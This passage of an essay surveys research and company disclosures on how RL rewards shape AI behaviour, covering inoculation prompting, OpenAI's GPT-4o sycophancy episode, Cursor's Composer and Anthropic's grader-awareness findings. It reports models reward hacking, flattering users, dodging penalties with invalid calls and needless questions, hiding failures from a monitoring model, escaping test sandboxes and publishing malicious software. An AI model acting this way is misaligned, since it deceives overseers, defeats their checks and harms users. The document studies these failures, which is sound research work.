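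In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the effect to a limited extent in open models. The most extreme examples came from models that had learned about the hacks from a prompt, but some models that had learned about them from documents misbehaved more often overall. An Olmo model with 7 billion parameters was among the worst. So an Olmo model can learn a harmful general lesson from reward if it already knows about the hacks and its training tasks allow them. Those conditions may have been largely missing from the ordinary training that vigji examined.

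Misalignment was also more common in a version of the training in which the model reasoned about the hack. The versions also differed in a training penalty, so the reasoning may not have been the cause. But a model whose reasoning identifies the hack as cheating could plausibly learn something different from one that finds the hack by chance.

### The same reward with different instructions

In inoculation prompting, which is based on this idea, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave it out when people use the model. During training, they might tell the coding agent, "These tests are only practice, so make them pass any way you can." If the agent deletes a test, it still receives a 1, but its instructions allowed the deletion, so the reward no longer favours an agent that deceives its developer over one that follows instructions.

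The method also works for morally neutral traits, which suggests a more mechanical explanation. Suppose a model gives brief answers 10% of the time when the prompt doesn't mention length and 95% of the time when the prompt asks for brevity. If training always favours brief answers, the rate can rise by 90 percentage points with the neutral prompt but only 5 with the request. A small change during training is likely to have only a small effect on later answers.

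*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this account with training that favoured playful, brief answers. With neutral training prompts, the model learned both traits. When the training prompts included an instruction to be brief, the model still became almost as playful on new, neutral prompts but learned hardly any of the brevity. If the instruction is so strong that it produces more of a trait than the training favours, training reduces the trait, and the model may end up showing less of it than it did at the start.

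However, the model still learns the behaviour. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models to write insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil. The models showed no emergent misalignment when later given no system prompt or one that asked for honesty and helpfulness. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even a prompt that told the model to write secure code had an effect. A developer who tested only the default prompt would therefore miss misalignment that an ordinary mention of coding could trigger.

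MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy that narrows the difference between what developers intend and what they reward. Although the reward stays the same, a few words before the attempt can change how the model generalises, even if those words give no reason and aren't true.

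### Rewarding good conduct

If rewards for cheating can make a model worse in unrelated situations, rewards for honesty might make it better. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with realistic conversations that a language model had written to assess 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas of life. In one, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a study the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it exists. In another, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating their software while most of them are working.

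Each conversation had its own written criteria for a good response. In the turmeric case, the criteria required the assistant to clearly withdraw the claim, invent no sources, distinguish evidence about Crohn's disease from evidence about a related illness, and offer only claims that the user could check. The grader used these criteria to reward the model's response, but the model received only the reward, without the criteria or an explanation of why honesty matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, by contrast, the model imitated responses that discussed reasons.

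These conversations made up 5% of the training, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. A baseline model used only the standard data, with the same amount of computation. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a version whose 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and tested it on other subjects.

| Conversations used | Evaluations that improved | Significant improvements | Significant declines | Average change |
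|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 44 of 53 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only, tested outside health | 17 of 19 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

The health version is the most informative about generalisation. Its added conversations had nothing to do with programming, but its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. It also became less deceptive in its written reasoning. Transfer occurred in the other direction too, as a version trained without conversations about health or science improved on health evaluations.

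To test whether the improvement came from the conversations themselves, which were full of dilemmas that ordinary training lacks, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good conduct improved significantly on seven, so the improvement depended on what was rewarded.

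Some of the gain came with more refusals, whose share rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered, the model trained on good conduct still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also matched or beat the baseline on every test of ability they reported, including science questions and software engineering.

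The new behaviour was also harder to undo with a prompt. Telling the models to give careless medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but the other model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally, so the other model had not become generally resistant to instructions.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained models to give bad medical advice. The model rewarded for good conduct lost 0.07 points on general questions about alignment, while a model with no reinforcement learning lost 0.46. This comparison does not include the usual baseline, so any long reinforcement learning run might have given similar protection.

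The model may instead have learned to satisfy stricter graders. Graders of alignment tests tend to look for honesty, caution and openness to correction, so a reward-seeking model that had learned this would also have improved on most of the 53 evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 evaluations based on real conversations from OpenAI's products, which should look less like tests. The model beat the baseline on 14 of them, but by a smaller average of 3.6 points. Contrastive documents could provide a more direct test. If the model stayed honest after reading that its grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, its honesty would not depend on what it thought the grader rewarded.

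### How much of this is due to scalar reward?

Redwood's models and Jagadeesh and colleagues' models both learned from numerical rewards, but the former learned to please a grader and the latter learned to cheat less. A scalar reward, which gives a model one number per attempt, can therefore support either kind of generalisation and does not in itself teach dishonesty. The results depended heavily on what the grader measured. Redwood's checker looked only at whether the tests passed, while OpenAI's grader used separate criteria for each conversation, and these described specific failures.

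As in other training with rubrics, OpenAI's detailed criteria reached the learner only through the reward. The comparison with general helpfulness changed what the grader looked for, but not how much of the grader's judgement reached the learner. It therefore cannot show whether the learner would have learned more from seeing the criteria directly.

A direct test of richer feedback could train three copies of the same model on the same conversations, with the same grader. The first copy would receive the total score. The second would learn from the verdict on each criterion, perhaps by self-distillation, and the third would also learn the reason for each criterion. Researchers would need to give each copy the same amount of practice, measure the grader gap and the models' behaviour in areas they had not trained on, and repeat the training several times to allow for chance.

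Richer feedback would not necessarily produce a more honest model. The late o3 checkpoint used information about its grader to decide whether to keep a promise, and a model with that tendency could use written feedback the same way.

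## Observations from deployed systems

Developers of commercial models combine many kinds of feedback in a single training run, at a scale that most outside researchers cannot match. A few developers have described how this training changed their models, often after something went wrong.

### Rewarding a thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

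OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, including ones for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its model spec. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.54. If it counts for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.55. Once approval's share passes one third, training encourages the flattery it used to discourage. Starting from 10%, one change that adds 15 percentage points to approval's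 share would leave it below that threshold, at 25%, but two such changes would raise it to 40%. This fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the facts in a reply or liked being agreed with. It also records a first reaction, and OpenAI admitted in its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Written comments would not necessarily have been better, since a user who enjoys flattery might praise it at length.

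OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy partly because they relied on information similar to the training feedback. Before the release, the company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between responses and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. Its other behavioural tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, although they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In this case the testers' vague impressions were more useful than the numbers, but OpenAI doesn't report how often such impressions are false alarms.

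Three days after the release began, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

The thumbs-up reward probably contributed to the sycophancy, but how much is unknown. The same update changed how the model used memory and trained it on fresher data, and OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results for a version without the new reward. Its initial statement described user ratings as a regular part of training, so it is unclear how much the update increased their influence.

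### Learning from what users do next

Users also react to a model through what they do with its work and what they write next. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trains its Composer model on these reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests the result. A cycle takes about five hours, so the training data stays close to on-policy, coming from the current version or a very recent one.

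In a comparison on real users, the updated model's code edits persisted 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The gains are modest, and the account gives neither the original rates nor a margin of error. The updated model's response time was also 10.3% shorter, which could have pleased users even if its code was no better.

A follow-up such as "you broke the date parser" identifies a fault, but in this method it can affect the model only through a reward. Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, it started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

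Composer can avoid a likely penalty by making an invalid call or asking an unnecessary question, because both earn 0. Suppose a good edit earns +1 and a bad one earns −1. On a task that Composer completes 30% of the time, an edit earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so asking an unnecessary question scores better. Jackson and colleagues describe the invalid calls as deliberate, but reinforcement could produce the same habit without any intention to cheat. They fixed the invalid calls by counting them as bad examples. They noticed the unnecessary questions because Composer was making far fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

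Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because those users are trying to get something done. This is more convincing for code than for conversation, since a programmer soon notices a program that crashes, while a flattered ChatGPT user may leave satisfied. Even for code, Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour, before many faults appear. If Composer deleted a leap-year test, the user might keep the edit for years before anything visibly failed.

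Cursor expects that as Composer takes on longer tasks, feedback will become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### A hint at one point in a long attempt

For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor added written feedback that targets individual mistakes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, receives the error "Tool not found", then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the task. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. If the attempt scores better than others at the same task, GRPO makes the mistaken call more likely.

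Cursor inserts a short hint just before a mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then applies self-distillation only to the message that contained the mistake, using the model with the hint as the teacher. Cursor still trains on the final reward for the whole attempt.

The hint contains the information needed to correct the call but no reason why it matters. A person or program also has to find the mistake before the method can correct it.

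Cursor used the method for several behaviours, including coding style and communication. These are difficult to improve with a single final reward, because a confusing explanation may not stop the code from working. The company says Composer 2.5 is better overall than Composer 2, but has not reported how much of the gain came from the hints. Both models started from the same open model, Kimi K2.5, but Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, many of them harder, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that its reinforcement learning also rewarded brevity and elegance. The comparison therefore does not show how well the method works, though the case does show that a commercial developer found it practical for attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

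The same training run produced reward hacking. In some tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a real codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools. Cursor doesn't mention using hints to discourage them, so we can't tell from this case whether written feedback could have helped.

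### Notes to a reviewer who wasn't there

Anthropic also monitored for reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview, which it later released only to selected organisations. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two habits that led to this decision.

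The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic changed the training environments before continuing, to keep the model from learning the same habits again.

The disclaimers show how a reward for good conduct can go wrong. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that such rewards could make a model behave better on a wide range of tasks, but their grader used detailed criteria written for each conversation. Anthropic doesn't describe how it calculated the honesty reward, so it's unclear whether more specific criteria would have prevented the problem. It also hasn't reported what would have happened if training had continued.

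By April, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. During this review, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

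### What models think about their graders

Anthropic reported further signs of attention to graders in the system cards for its next models. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that its developer publishes at release. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, an automated review of several hundred thousand attempts from the model's training found more mentions of graders and hidden tests than the researchers remembered from earlier models.

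In one case, an early version of the model was adding a post to a business's social media schedule. Nothing in the task mentioned grading, but the model listed what "the grader" would probably check. In another, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show a different date, and didn't ask the user about the discrepancy.

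A model can also think about its grader without writing those thoughts down. To look for this, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each of tens of thousands of attempts and had another model judge the descriptions.

| Sign in Opus 4.8's training | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Written speculation about satisfying a grader in a way that departed from the task | About 0.1% |
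| Internal signs of thinking about a grader, with no mention of one in the prompt or the output | About 5% |
| Internal signs of exploiting a grader, including attempts whose prompts mentioned grading | 0.5% |

These figures are rough because the autoencoder can describe things that aren't there and a sample of 50 tokens can miss real ones. Anthropic does not trust the tool to give precise rates, and the averages may not apply to the finished model. Anthropic also found no clear written examples in the final version, and Opus 4.8 was more honest about its own work than earlier models. In one test, it failed to mention important problems in its code 3.7% of the time. But when Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review the assessment, it pointed out that there was no specific test for a model gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

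Opus 4.8 exploited a grader in at least one case outside training. During internal use at Anthropic, a second model read the last 400 kilobytes of its work and, if tests were failing, sent it a message to keep going. Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced this message and decided that some of the failures did not reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough passing output to push the old failures out of the 400 kilobytes that the second model read. Anthropic describes such behaviour as very rare. The feedback was in words but indicated only that the goal was not yet met, and Opus 4.8 treated it as an obstacle.

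Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, examined whether attention to graders affects behaviour. The study used another version of the model on coding tasks. Grader awareness was highest in environments where a model judged the work and the risk of exploiting that judge was high, and there it increased during training on all three measures. A model judge can reward things that a test suite misses, but it also gives the model being trained more ways to score well without doing better work. The environments differed in other ways too, so the type of grader may not explain the whole difference.

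The researchers then identified patterns of internal activity associated with being graded and suppressed them. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, although its solutions to the coding problems stayed largely the same. This shows that the model's representation of a grader caused some of the behaviour that earned reward, rather than only correlating with it.

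Signs of grader awareness were much less common in Anthropic's ordinary internal use of the model, so a habit that depends on this awareness could appear in training and fade afterwards. But when the researchers made training prompts look more like real requests, the three habits became less common although grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits. Suppressing grader awareness did not cause any serious increase in misbehaviour. The researchers didn't try strengthening it, which would have tested more directly whether it encourages cheating.

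A model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it. Højmark and colleagues, who measured growing reward-seeking in o3, consider the two system cards consistent with their result but not direct measurements of reward-seeking. They also cite reports of similar reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the pattern is not limited to one company.

Mistakes in training may also make a model's written account of its motives unreliable. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning in Claude Mythos Preview's training to the reward function. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reward that depends on a model's reasoning can teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic added safeguards against this during the April freeze.

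### Searching for the cause of an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to attack a fictional target and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

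Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 of its own environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is much stronger evidence than the incidents, because it compares one model before and after a known change. But the experiment used only flawed environments, which normal training would mix with sound ones, and it did not test whether written corrections or reasons would have prevented the misbehaviour.

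In the most serious of the real incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic at first concluded that its models had believed this. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it decided that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue the task.

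Anthropic could not find a single root cause for this bias in its training. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as the runs went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced it in a separate test. Anthropic had access to the models, their training data and their full transcripts, but its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

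Large-scale use can reveal failures too rare or too specific for an experiment to find. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity, one of which its first, smaller search had missed. But outsiders depend on what companies decide to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the amount of alarming information Anthropic had volunteered in August 2026, but only on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst. An agreement that gives METR's investigators access to transcripts and staff should provide some independent evidence about the four incidents.

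Even complete disclosure about a deployed model would not show how different feedback would have changed it. To test this, OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up reward, and Cursor could retrain Composer 2.5 without the hints, keeping everything else the same. Neither company has published such a comparison.
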